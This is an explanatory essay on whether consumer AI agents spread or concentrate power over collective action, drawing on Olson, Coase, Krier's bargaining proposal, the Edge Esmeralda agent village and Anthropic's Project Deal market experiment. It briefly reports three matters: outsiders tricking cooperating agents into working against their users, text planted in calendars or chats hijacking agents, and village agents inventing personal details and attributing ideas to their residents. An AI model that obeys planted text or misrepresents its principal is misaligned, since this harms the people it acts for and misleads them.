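# How widely available AI agents affect who holds power over collective action

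## AI agents, collective action and the two opposed arguments

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It takes a goal from the principal, then plans and carries out many steps towards it with little supervision. During 2026 most of the largest AI companies began selling or giving agents to ordinary customers, and writers disagree about how this will affect the balance of power in society. Some expect agents to let individuals and small groups organise, bargain and act on a scale that only large organisations could manage before. Others expect power to move towards whoever controls the models, computing hardware and websites that agents need.

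Power over collective action is the ability to start, block or steer what a group does. In an apartment building, a tenant can start a campaign for repairs by persuading the other tenants to demand them, the landlord can block it by locking the only meeting room, and whoever writes the list of demands can steer it. Different people may hold these abilities, so a technology that makes collective action easier to start doesn't necessarily make it harder to block.

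### What current agents do

A chatbot answers a question, and the user does the rest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* uses ordering dinner to show how agents differ. A chatbot can suggest a restaurant, while a "dot", the personal agent that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, can browse several delivery services, fill a cart at each, estimate tax and tip, and send the user the totals to choose from. A dot keeps working after the user has left. Each one has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 applications, according to Harsh Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI*.

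Muse, the agent that Meta launched in September 2026, does much the same. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it turns a goal into a plan, opens a browser, fills in forms and negotiates, and it asks before it sends an email or buys anything. Google's Gemini Spark keeps running while the user's laptop is closed or phone is locked. Other agents include Anthropic's Duet, SpaceX's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Copilot, according to Max von Thun's *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*.

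AI agents are widely available, but access depends on the country and often on a paid plan. Muse is free for most uses in the United States, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month (ETV Bharat, *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding*, 2026). OpenAI first offered Dots to adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, but at launch it excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). In Australia, Google offered Spark to paying subscribers (Google, *Introducing Gemini Spark*, 2026). The potential audience is much larger. More than 900 million people use the Gemini app each month, though that figure covers the whole app, not just Spark (Google, *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*, 2026).

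Agents also work in teams. An engineer at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). In 30 hours, a similar team turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem and solved it in a few days. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* treats such teams as a way to turn more computing power into more work, at least up to a point. It also warns that agents trained to cooperate might be tricked by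 outsiders into working against their own users.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for treating agents as delegates rather than as better tools. First, someone who runs many agents in parallel is like a manager with a workforce. Second, agents increasingly deal with other agents, so the outcome of a negotiation or an auction may come to depend on whose agents are stronger rather than on the people involved. Delegation can also create a conflict of interest that tools mostly don't, because the company that runs an agent may have a stake in what the agent buys. Von Thun argues that users have no way of telling whose interests the agent serves.

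### Why groups with a common interest fail to act

A collective action problem arises when a group would gain by acting together, but each member does better by leaving the effort to others. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that a shared interest is not enough to make a large group act, because one member's contribution barely changes the outcome and members who contribute nothing still benefit.

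Suppose a project costs $100,000 and is worth $20 to each of 10,000 people. If they split the cost equally, each pays $10. Taking part also takes effort, such as reading the proposal, going to meetings and following up with neighbours. If each person would pay $15 to avoid that effort, a participant ends up with 20 − 10 − 15 = −$5, and sensible people don't take part. Now suppose an agent does the reading and following up, and each person would pay only $1 to avoid the effort that remains. A participant then ends up with 20 − 10 − 1 = $9.

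| | Effort costs $15 | Effort costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part | −$5 | $9 |
| Stays out while the others pay | $20 | $20 |
| Advantage of staying out | $25 | $11 |

Somebody who stays out while the others pay still gains $20. (The others must cover the missing $10, about a tenth of a cent each.) In general, if the benefit is *V*, the payment *p* and the effort *e*, a participant gets *V* − *p* − *e* and a free-rider gets *V*, so staying out is better by *p* + *e*. An agent can push *e* towards zero but does not change *p*, so in this example the advantage of free-riding never falls below $10.

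The agent does change whether the project is worth organising. When effort costs $15 per person, the 10,000 participants bear $250,000 in payments and effort for a benefit of $200,000, so the group is right not to organise it. When effort costs $1 per person, they bear $110,000 and the group would gain $90,000, but free-riding stands in the way.

Groups can get around free-riding by changing the rules, for example with a contract that takes effect only if all 10,000 people sign. A single refusal cancels the project, so anyone who refuses gets nothing, whereas each person gains $9 if everyone signs. But this also lets any member hold out for a bribe. If the contract needs only 9,000 signatures, each signer pays $11.11 and keeps $7.89, while the 1,000 who don't sign can again free-ride and collect $20 each. Agents could make such contracts much cheaper to draft and check, but someone would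 still have to enforce them.

Olson also argued that small groups with large stakes have an advantage. If the same project would cost a single firm $60,000, that firm has nobody to persuade and can spend up to that sum on blocking it. Agents also make it cheaper to block the project.

The $15 of effort is an example of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the people concerned, reaching an agreement with them and enforcing it. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay on AI and the state, argues that these costs shape institutions. When the costs change a great deal, old institutions can lose their reason for existing.

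### The argument that agents disperse power

Spelled out as a chain of premises, the case for dispersal runs as follows.

1. Transaction costs stop many groups with a common interest from acting on it. Economists broadly accept this, though nobody knows how many groups it holds back.
2. Agents cut those costs far enough for people to reach agreements that they would not have reached otherwise. Experiments can test this, by giving people agents and looking at the agreements that result.
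3. People without much money can get agents that are good enough. Prices and subscription terms bear on this, as do experiments that set weaker agents against stronger ones.
4. Websites, banks and public bodies accept what the agents do. Lawsuits and access rules show whether they will.
5. Wealthy opponents do not gain as much from the same technology as small groups do. The best test is a real campaign in which money is at stake.

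If every premise holds, individuals and small groups gain power relative to large organisations. Without the premise about wealthy opponents, it follows only that small groups can do more than they used to, and they could still lose relative power.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI agents could lower transaction costs by gathering information, negotiating and enforcing terms, which could make "Coasean bargains" practical. These bargains, named after the economist Ronald Coase, are private agreements between those who cause a harm and those who suffer it. They could replace regulation that can only permit or forbid. Krier has also developed the idea into a separate proposal for bargaining by agents.

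*AI and Leviathan* uses an older example, ride-hailing apps, that supports one part of the chain and undermines another. The apps greatly reduced the transaction costs of matching drivers with passengers, and in New York City the taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. A fall in transaction costs can therefore quickly upset an established order. But the power to set the market's rules passed from a public commission to private platforms such as Uber, and drivers and passengers gained little say over the terms.

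### The argument that agents concentrate power

A gatekeeper is anyone who can refuse others something their agents need, such as a model, computing power or access to a website. According to the concentration argument, agents will make gatekeepers more important.

1. A few companies control what agents need. Evidence about downloadable models, and about who can obtain chips, tests this.
2. Users cannot easily leave. Personal agents are too new for good evidence here.
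3. Gatekeepers refuse access, or grant it on terms that suit themselves, and the people they refuse have no adequate substitute. Disputes over access can test this case by case.
4. Those with better agents, or more of them, do better at the expense of those with worse. Experiments can test this too.
5. Courts, legislatures and competitors fail to hold the gatekeepers back. Rulings and new laws will show how far that is true.

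Von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, gives most weight to how hard it is for users to switch agents. An agent that has learned someone's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email is harder to replace than a chatbot. Google, Meta and Microsoft also start with an advantage because they bundle their agents with their existing products, such as Search and Android for Google, WhatsApp and Instagram for Meta, and Office for Microsoft. Von Thun concludes that a few firms could soon dominate the market.

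His article is advocacy, but some of its points support the opposing argument. He grants that the market for agents is still competitive and that many of the harms are only beginning to appear. He also observes that AI models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks. If that continues, control of a model matters less, and his argument has to depend on control of accounts, platforms and computing power instead.

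The dispersal and concentration arguments are partly compatible, because agents could give millions of people the ability to start collective action while a few firms keep the ability to block it. Analyses of AI-enabled coups present an extreme version of the concentration argument, in which AI systems replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler would otherwise need.

### Three ways in which agents can be unequal

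Both arguments depend on who gets which agents. Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal availability, quality or number of agents.

For an AI agent to be available to someone, a company must first offer it where they live, the law must permit it and the infrastructure must exist. The person must also be able to use it, which depends on price, language and digital skill. In September 2026, a Pro subscriber in London could not get a dot, despite having the money and presumably the skill, solely because the seller did not permit it.

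An agent's quality includes the reasoning ability of its underlying model, its speed, its reliability, its access to outside tools and data, and what Sharp and colleagues call disposition. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and access to tools to matter most. Cheap models may narrow the gap in reasoning while a platform still denies an agent access. The quality users get already depends on what they pay. In October 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Luna for chat on its free and Go plans, and GPT-6 Sol on Plus and higher plans. Of its Pro plans, only the one at $500 a month included the fastest service for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots.

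Quantity is the number of agents that one person or organization can run. According to Mediasat, Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens (chunks of text) of output. If a thousand agents each wrote a million tokens, the output alone would cost $40,000. That is a modest project budget for a corporation but more than most tenants' associations can afford.

The advantage of running more agents depends on how quickly the gains from adding them shrink. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results, most of all on harder tasks. They also cite research in which the gains shrank sharply because the agents were too similar and duplicated one another's work. Several weaker agents with different models or roles can outperform one stronger agent. If the gains shrink early, a neighbourhood group with ten varied agents may not be far behind a company with ten thousand. Otherwise,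 the company's advantage grows with its budget.

Sharp and colleagues see some forces widening access to agents and others keeping it unequal. Companies offer cheap basic agents to win users, then charge for better planning and larger teams of agents. The likely result is broad access to basic systems but lasting inequality in the most valuable uses. Once a developer releases a model for download, it can no longer withhold the model, but access then depends on hardware and engineering skill. These gaps matter more when people depend on agents, because those with the fewest alternatives will probably rely on their agents most and suffer most when the service fails.

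This framework has little measurement behind it so far. Sharp and colleagues ask for figures on agent use by income and region, comparisons of free and premium agents on the same tasks, and controlled contests between stronger and weaker agents. Some of the conditions they assume are also changing fast. Their revision of 28 August 2026 describes agents as not yet widely deployed, and Muse and dots came out the following month.

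### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues are mainly concerned with the state, which the argument about inequality between users leaves out. They start from the "narrow corridor" theory of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. It holds that liberty survives only while the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AI could push a country out of the corridor towards either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that overpowers its citizens, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern.

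The push towards despotism comes from AI systems that can monitor people with little human labour. They can watch camera feeds continuously, whereas police would once have reviewed the footage after somebody reported a crime. Many laws are tolerable only because officers enforce them with discretion. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police mostly overlook this when people do it. When the software did it, the regulator could see every instance, and a recall followed in 2022. Enforcing laws that completely against people would seem draconian.

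The opposing argument is that AI agents could weaken the state. Organisations that run on hundreds or thousands of agents might outcompete traditional hierarchies, including government departments, and billions of agents acting for their users might generate more activity than a state can follow. *AI and Leviathan* describes an openly speculative scenario for the United States in which AI lobbyists flood congressional offices with emails, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, disputes move to private arbitration and neighbourhoods buy their own surveillance. By the 2040s, private infrastructure companies decide whether a new AI system can be deployed, instead of the government. Much of the power the state loses in this scenario goes to private gatekeepers rather than the public.

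Bullock and colleagues are reasoning about artificial general intelligence, by which they mean systems that match or beat the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks, so none of this is evidence about present-day agents. No one can measure how wide the corridor is, either. They say the point of balance varies with a country's history, culture and economy, so a single case can show at most which way a country is moving, not how close it is to the edge.

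Their history suggests that technology alone does not settle the outcome. Industrialisation made mass movements easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democratic states adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. For AI, Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, human oversight and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. They also accept that public safety may justify limits on who can use the most powerful coordination tools, much as governments restrict access to dangerous biotechnology. Such limits deliberately create a gatekeeper, because someone must decide who qualifies.

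## A village that gave its residents AI agents

Whether agents disperse power depends partly on whether they make bargaining easy enough for large groups. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, argues that they could. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In June 2026 a temporary village in California, partly inspired by the essay, gave its residents agents, which helped them find events, meet one another and hand out a small community fund. A separate experiment gave agents goods to barter and tested whether they could trade without a market.

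### Coase's argument about bargaining

Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people could settle many conflicts over harm without a regulator. Suppose a factory would gain $800,000 by raising its emissions, and each of 10,000 residents puts their own harm at $50, for a total of $500,000. If the residents have a legal right to refuse, the factory can pay them any sum between $500,000 and $800,000 and both sides gain. If the harm came to $900,000, no payment would benefit both sides, and emissions would stay as they are.

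Coase's more surprising claim is that the level of emissions doesn't depend on who holds the legal right.

| | Harm of $500,000 | Harm of $900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents hold the right | Factory pays them and emits more | Factory can't afford to pay, so emissions stay put |
| Factory holds the right | Factory emits more and pays nothing | Residents pay the factory not to |

Emissions are the same down each column, but who pays whom depends on who holds the right. When the harm is $500,000, the residents either receive at least that much or suffer the harm without compensation.

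In practice, bargaining costs money. In the first case, a deal creates a surplus of $800,000 − $500,000 = $300,000. If finding the residents, agreeing terms and signing them up costs $40 each, the total is $400,000 and the deal isn't worth making. At $1 each, the total is $10,000 and $290,000 of the surplus is left. Krier expects agents to reduce costs in this way, and suggests that legal work that costs $10,000 today might one day cost pennies in computing.

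### A coalition of 10,000 residents

Krier's own example also has a factory and 10,000 residents, each with an agent. Spelled out, the bargain would go roughly like this.

1. Each agent has built up a model of its principal from conversations and past choices. It might record, for instance, that a resident has a child with asthma.
2. The factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the agents contact one another.
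3. They form a coalition and work out a sum that their principals would accept.
4. The coalition announces that sum, some number of millions of dollars, as a single price that is not open to negotiation.
5. The factory pays or drops the plan.

The agents would solve only part of the collective action problem, though Krier writes that they would solve it instantly. Free-riding matters little when the factory has to pay, because residents needn't contribute any money. But if the factory holds the right to pollute, residents must raise the money themselves, and free-riding becomes a problem again because agents reduce the effort of taking part but not the payment.

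The fourth step also assumes that the coalition can bind its members. If the factory can make separate, cheaper deals with individual residents, the collective price won't hold.

### Hold-outs and the pooled offer

When a buyer needs every resident's consent, any one of them can hold out for an absurd price. Krier gives the example of a developer who wants to put an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. The homeowners pool their agents in a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every homeowner receives the same price. Krier argues that homeowners therefore do best by entering their true minimum, because exaggerating might kill the deal and wouldn't raise their own payment.

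The claim about the payment doesn't always hold. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and the developer will pay up to $240,000 in total. A common price that satisfies all three must be at least $60,000 each, or $180,000. If the third homeowner claims to need $80,000, the common price rises to $80,000, the developer still pays, and the third homeowner gains $20,000 by lying. The risk of losing the deal discourages exaggeration, but a homeowner can still profit from it.

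The developer could instead name a price per home, which members could only accept or refuse. Nobody would then gain by lying. But an offer of $50,000 would fail, because one homeowner really does want more. The club could accept the offer only if it had the power to overrule its members, but Krier wants the club to work without anyone surrendering their property rights.

Krier adds two rules against obstruction. People who habitually name very high prices would lose voting weight or pay a regular fee based on the price they claim. At 1% a year, somebody who says their home is worth $10 million would owe $100,000 each year. A coalition that vetoes a project would have to compensate everyone who loses from the veto, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. Both rules need an authority that can collect money from people who don't want to pay.

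### The objections Krier admits

Krier accepts that wealth distorts these bargains. A poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now. People also tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, so whoever starts with a right is likely to keep it. Krier would let democratic politics decide who starts with which rights, use equal votes instead of money for some community questions, and subsidise agents for people who can't afford them. A subsidised agent would help the farmer negotiate but wouldn't remove the need for cash that could lead the farmer to sell cheaply.

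Governments have trouble making credible promises because no outside body can enforce them, as a court enforces a contract between two companies. A ruler who accepts payment for leaving people alone today can exploit them tomorrow. Krier credits this point to Daron Acemoglu and replies that public records of agents' bargains, together with automated audits, would make breaking such promises more politically damaging. That helps only if someone can punish the government for what the records reveal.

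Ordinary deals need enforcement too. In another of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent agrees to pay a "clean air fee" to the people on a street. Setting the money aside in advance might be enough for small sums, but if the company refuses to pay, the residents need a court. Krier therefore keeps the state as a "framework guarantor" that defines property rights, enforces contracts and forbids acts too dangerous to price, such as releasing a pathogen. The proposal would replace much regulation, but it depends on courts and property law working well.

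### The Agent Village Experiment

Edge Esmeralda is a month-long "popup village" in Healdsburg, California, which in 2026 ran from 30 May to 27 June. Its organiser, Edge City, and the Cosmos Institute, which funds AI projects meant to help people flourish, offered a personal agent to everyone who stayed for more than a day. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, Krier's essay was one of several inspirations for the experiment. The experiment was not an independent test of the essay, because Cosmos had published the essay and Krier thanks two of the experiment's three leaders, Ivan Vendrov and Harry Law, for their comments on it. The third leader, Timour Kosters, co-founded Edge City.

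By the end of the month there were 239 agents, according to the organisers' report, *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* (Kosters, Law and Vendrov, 2026). An Italian article, *Edge Esmeralda* (beppegrillo.it, 2026), gives the number of participants as 850. If that is right, just over a quarter of them had an agent from the organisers.

Each agent kept its own memory and talked to its resident through the messaging app Telegram. It could search the calendar, book a place at an event, answer questions from the village's wiki and summarise the main group chat. Edge Esmeralda's onboarding talk, *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), says that the organisers gave each agent $25 of credit for using AI models and that the default model was fast and cheap. The talk also warned residents that cleverly written text in the calendar or the chat could easily trick the agents, so the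 organisers limited what the agents could do and had them ask for confirmation before acting.

The agents negotiated with one another over introductions between residents. Residents told their agents what they were looking for, such as a co-founder, a buyer for a spare bottle of milk or a new home for an 85-pound dog. A service called Index Network searched for residents whose wishes overlapped, and their agents then discussed the match. An agent could ask a question, demand evidence for a claim, suggest a different reason to meet, accept or refuse. If both agents saw a reason to continue, the two residents could decide for themselves whether to meet.

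### What the organisers counted

The organisers measured use mainly by counting records on their own and their partners' systems. Residents gave their agents 505 wishes, which led to the following results.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible connections that Index found | 9,688 | |
| Opportunities that residents saw | 572 | 5.9% |
| Opportunities that residents accepted | 147 | 25.7% |

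An accepted opportunity means the people involved started chatting. Kosters and colleagues tell stories of good matches, including two people who found they shared a niche hobby, but they don't report how many chats led to anything.

Agents made searching and screening very fast, and almost all the remaining delay came from waiting for people. For accepted connections, the median negotiation between agents took 4.9 seconds, while the median time from finding a match to both people saying yes was 20 hours.

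Residents sent 4,866 messages to their agents, or about 20 per agent over the month. The agents processed 17.5 billion tokens, about 3.6 million per message, so much of the computing presumably went to background work and rereading stored material. At first, people mostly asked practical questions, such as where dinner was. About 20 residents wrote their own policies for how their agents should negotiate.

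The nearest thing to collective action was a trip to the coast, an hour's drive away. One resident told their agent that they would love to organise it, and the agent passed the idea to other residents' agents. Someone who heard about the plan from their own agent then created the group and announced it on Telegram. The agents spread the idea privately with almost no effort from the person who had it, but a person still did the public organising.

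Kosters and colleagues suggest that agents could next handle conditional commitments, such as a promise to host a dinner if at least six others want to come. These resemble contracts that take effect only when enough people sign, and they would be directly relevant to free-riding. Their report gives no example of residents using them.

### The treasury and the constitution

Residents also used AI to divide a $10,000 community fund, which came with another $10,000 in matching money, through Simocracy, a project led by the technology company Protocol Labs. They created 82 "Sims", AI personas meant to represent them. Making a Sim took a five-minute interview, according to *What Can My Agent Do?*, Edge City's guide for residents. Each Sim had its own values, speaking style and "constitution", written principles for it to follow.

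The Sims judged 35 proposals over ten rounds, with $1,000 to give away in each. For every proposal, a Sim estimated how much good each additional amount of money would do. A program called the S-Process then combined the estimates and handed out the money in small steps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the same method for AI safety grants, according to Bhutan AI Residency (2026), another programme that uses Simocracy.

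For example, suppose the combined estimates value the first $100 for a sauna at 9 points and the second at 4, and the first $100 for printer filament at 6 points and the second at 5. With $300 to spend, the program gives the first $100 to the sauna and the next $200 to filament, because a second $100 for the sauna would add only 4 points.

The money went to projects and purchases that included a sauna, 3D-printer filament, a fellowship, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. The residents did not confirm the final allocation before the public ledger recorded it. The Italian article says residents made the final decision, which conflicts with the organisers' own account. One owner thought their Sim had voted "pretty much how I would have", while another had to correct a vote. Two comments can't show how well 82 Sims represented their owners, and a five-minute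 interview is a weak basis for spending other people's money. Kosters and colleagues themselves conclude that people must be able to approve, correct and withdraw decisions that agents make in their name.

They also worry about what residents lose by delegating. A resident with a Sim reads fewer proposals, hears fewer opposing arguments and takes less responsibility for the result. With agents, a decision could therefore formally represent more people even though fewer have thought about it.

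A resident of the village built a forum called Agent Commons, where agents wrote 469 public posts and worked on a "living constitution". Kosters and colleagues don't report that the residents adopted the constitution or that it bound anyone.

### What a self-selected group can show

The people at Edge Esmeralda were unusually likely to enjoy this. The event is for people at the cutting edge of science, technology and culture, according to Edge City's *Edge Esmeralda 2026 Wiki* (2026). Participants had also given up time, and often money, to be there. In *edge city recap*, the participant fazexpoint (2026) describes paying $800 for one week.

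The experiment had no control group either, so nobody can say how many of the 147 conversations would have happened without agents. People go to such villages to meet each other. When fazexpoint arrived, someone at the front desk asked about their interests and recommended events and people to talk to, much as the agents did.

Before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) promised more rigorous research. The organisers would register their hypotheses in advance, survey residents at the start and end, release an anonymised dataset by September and submit a paper by October. Neither the dataset nor the paper appears to have come out by early December 2026. One planned test would have compared the new connections made by people with active agents and people with dormant ones. The result would have been hard to interpret, because outgoing people may both use their agents more and make more friends.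 Giving agents to a random half of the residents would be better, but the agents would also affect the other half by introducing people and filling up events, so a clean test would need several villages, some with agents and some without.

The experiment shows that agents can find matches among hundreds of people in seconds, and that 82 personas can produce a spending plan. The failures are more informative, because a group of enthusiasts with technical help on hand should have had an easier time than most communities. The sign-up system was overloaded when dozens of people tried to create agents at once. Agents invented personal details about the people they represented and attributed ideas to them that they had never had. They also used up the shared credits.

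More introductions weren't always welcome. After one talk, four or five people messaged Vendrov to ask for a meeting, and arranging the meetings became a burden. Each request was reasonable, but together they used up attention that everybody needed. Kosters and colleagues conclude that agents can each serve their own user well and still cause problems for the village.

The village did not test Krier's central claim. The organisers predicted that agents would start trading time slots, access to venues and support in votes, but their report describes negotiations only over introductions. No agent bargained over a harm, and no coalition named a price to an opponent who had money at stake.

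### Agents that could not barter

An experiment by Imas and Krishnan came closer to testing bargaining itself. Each agent started with one good and had to end up with a specific other good to succeed. It could take one action per round.

Barter is hard because a swap needs two people who each want what the other has. Suppose Ana has apples and wants chickens, Ben has chickens and wants a toothbrush, and Cleo has a toothbrush and wants apples. No two of them can make a swap that satisfies both, but a three-way exchange would satisfy everyone. Barter gets harder as the group grows. In a group of *n* people whose wants are random, the person who has what Ana wants has a 1 in *n* − 1 chance of wanting what she has. A match is certain with two people, but the chance falls to 1 in 7 with eight and 1 in 11 with twelve. The number of pairs who might talk, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, is 1, 28 and 66 for those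 same group sizes.

Imas and Krishnan tried four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Barter between pairs | Worked in very small groups, but success fell below 50% by 8 to 12 agents |
| A central planner | Slightly better |
| Credit, with agents giving each other IOUs | A few more trades, but no lasting improvement |
| A shared exchange with money | 100% success, and faster |

In the third arrangement, the agents could have passed IOUs around as a kind of money. They recognised in conversation that this was the smart thing to do, but they never did it. Much simpler programs have managed something similar. In *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990) studied how programs that learned from repeated trading could come to use one of the goods as money. So the agents' failure to circulate IOUs doesn't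 show that artificial agents can never develop money by themselves.

The 100% figure also needs careful interpretation. Imas and Krishnan assume an exchange that works perfectly, and prices stayed fixed in their run with eight agents, so the agents did not have to discover what anything was worth. Imas and Krishnan also introduced the exchange and the money together, which makes it harder to tell which one produced the result. The central planner, a hub without money, had helped only a little, which suggests that the money mattered.

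Imas and Krishnan describe their models only as state of the art. Models have improved so much during 2026 that the success rate below 50% isn't a good measure of current agents. Matching wants in pairs is difficult whatever the model, though a better one might find the three-way trades that these agents missed.

### Later experiments with other markets

Later work examines whether the rules of exchange matter, though it doesn't repeat the barter test. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) ran otherwise identical economies of language-model agents under five sets of trading rules and attributed the differences in results to the rules. Under one set, the program paired buyers and sellers at random and each made a single proposal, which can block trades that would benefit both sides.

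But a market that works for people may not work for agents. In a double auction, buyers and sellers post offers and can accept each other's. Human traders reach an efficient result this way, meaning that the goods go to the buyers who value them most. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) examines whether agents do the same and argues that there is no reason to assume so in advance. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about matching mechanisms, such as the rules that assign students to schools, when agents make the decisions on people's behalf. The doubt also applies to Krier's bargaining club, because its rules work only if agents respond to incentives as the theory predicts.

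Krishnan and Imas also simulated the overload that Vendrov noticed in the village. In Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, customers look for contractors, and agents improve the matches by inferring what customers want from their own descriptions. But when every customer has an agent, contractors receive five times as many requests, the share they answer falls from 48% to 2%, and the net benefit drops by 88%. Adding prices recovers most of the loss, because customers no longer need to message everyone to show how much they want something. These figures depend on the simulation's settings, but the overload has the same cause as in the village, where sending a request came to take almost no effort while people still had limited time to answer.

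### Who runs the institutions

These experiments suggest that agents can replace some of the work of institutions but still need to operate within them. The village's agents took over part of the job of a noticeboard, a receptionist and a grants committee. They relied on rules set by others for deciding who was a resident, which matches to show and how to turn 82 opinions into a budget. Imas and Krishnan write that a larger economy of agents would need ways to establish identity, make payments, quote prices, track reputations and bring buyers and sellers together.

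Somebody has to run all this, and whoever does can refuse access or tilt the results. In the village, several organisations shared the job.

| Function | Who provided it | What the provider could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, tickets and calendar | EdgeOS, built by SimpleFi | Who could get an agent |
| Introductions | Index Network | Which 572 of 9,688 possible connections residents saw |
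| Community fund | Simocracy, led by Protocol Labs | How the Sims' judgements became grants |
| Credit for AI models | Cosmos Institute and Foresight Institute | How much the agents could do |

There is no sign that any of them abused this position, and they had little reason to in a friendly village with $10,000 at stake. People would have more reason to seek control of a service that did the same for a city's planning disputes. Kosters and colleagues expect systems that match people's intentions to quickly become politically relevant, because these systems influence whom people meet and which plans they hear about.

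Krier hopes that competition will discipline agent providers, since users can easily leave a bad agent. But an exchange is harder to leave, because it is useful only if other traders use it too. A homeowner who distrusts the neighbourhood's bargaining club gains little by joining another one alone. Krier's other safeguards are courts and elected governments, so the proposal works best where those already restrain powerful people.

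The village did give residents some control over the software. Its code was public, and they could add functions to their agents, connect agents they already used and build new services such as Agent Commons. They had less control over the supply of credit. Residents who already had a paid ChatGPT subscription could run their agents on it, so running out of shared credit mattered most to those without one.

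## A market in which some people had weaker agents

The residents of Edge Esmeralda all started with the same default model, so we can't learn from the village what happens when some people have better agents than others. Anthropic tested this on its own staff in December 2025, in a second-hand market where agents did all the buying and selling. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people with weaker agents sold for less and paid more, and they generally didn't notice.

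### How the market worked

Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. After the experiment, each received a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. At one employee's request, their agent talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

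The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software picked an agent at random for each turn, and that agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. People could not step in or approve anything once trading began, and one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

The market ran four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and participants later met to hand over the goods. They learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after filling in a survey.

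Haiku was assigned at random, so this is much cleaner evidence than anything from the village. The main estimates also adjust for some people having better things to sell. But the traders were colleagues at an AI company spending money they had just received, and Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot with self-selected participants. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth having.

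### What the stronger model was worth

The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | Estimate | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 | 0.9 to 3.3 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 | 0.2 lower to 13.5 higher |
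| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 | $0.50 to $4.40 lower |

The average item cost $20.05 and the median item $12, so a couple of dollars is a sizeable share of the price. A few gaps were much wider. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold it for $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic also compared 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and they fetched $3.64 more on average with Opus (p = 0.011). The price estimates cover only completed sales, so they overstate how much better Opus haggled if it was also better at finding keen buyers.

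The price advantage is almost entirely a transfer from one person to another. If buyer and seller both upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the seller's upgrade raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, a net change of 23 cents. Opus users' extra deals may also be partly a transfer, since Haiku users might otherwise have made some of them. There is no sign that weaker agents reduced the total amount of trade. The agents completed 782 deals across all four markets, with 186 in the all-Opus market that counted and an average of 199 in the three markets that didn't.

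### Why nobody complained

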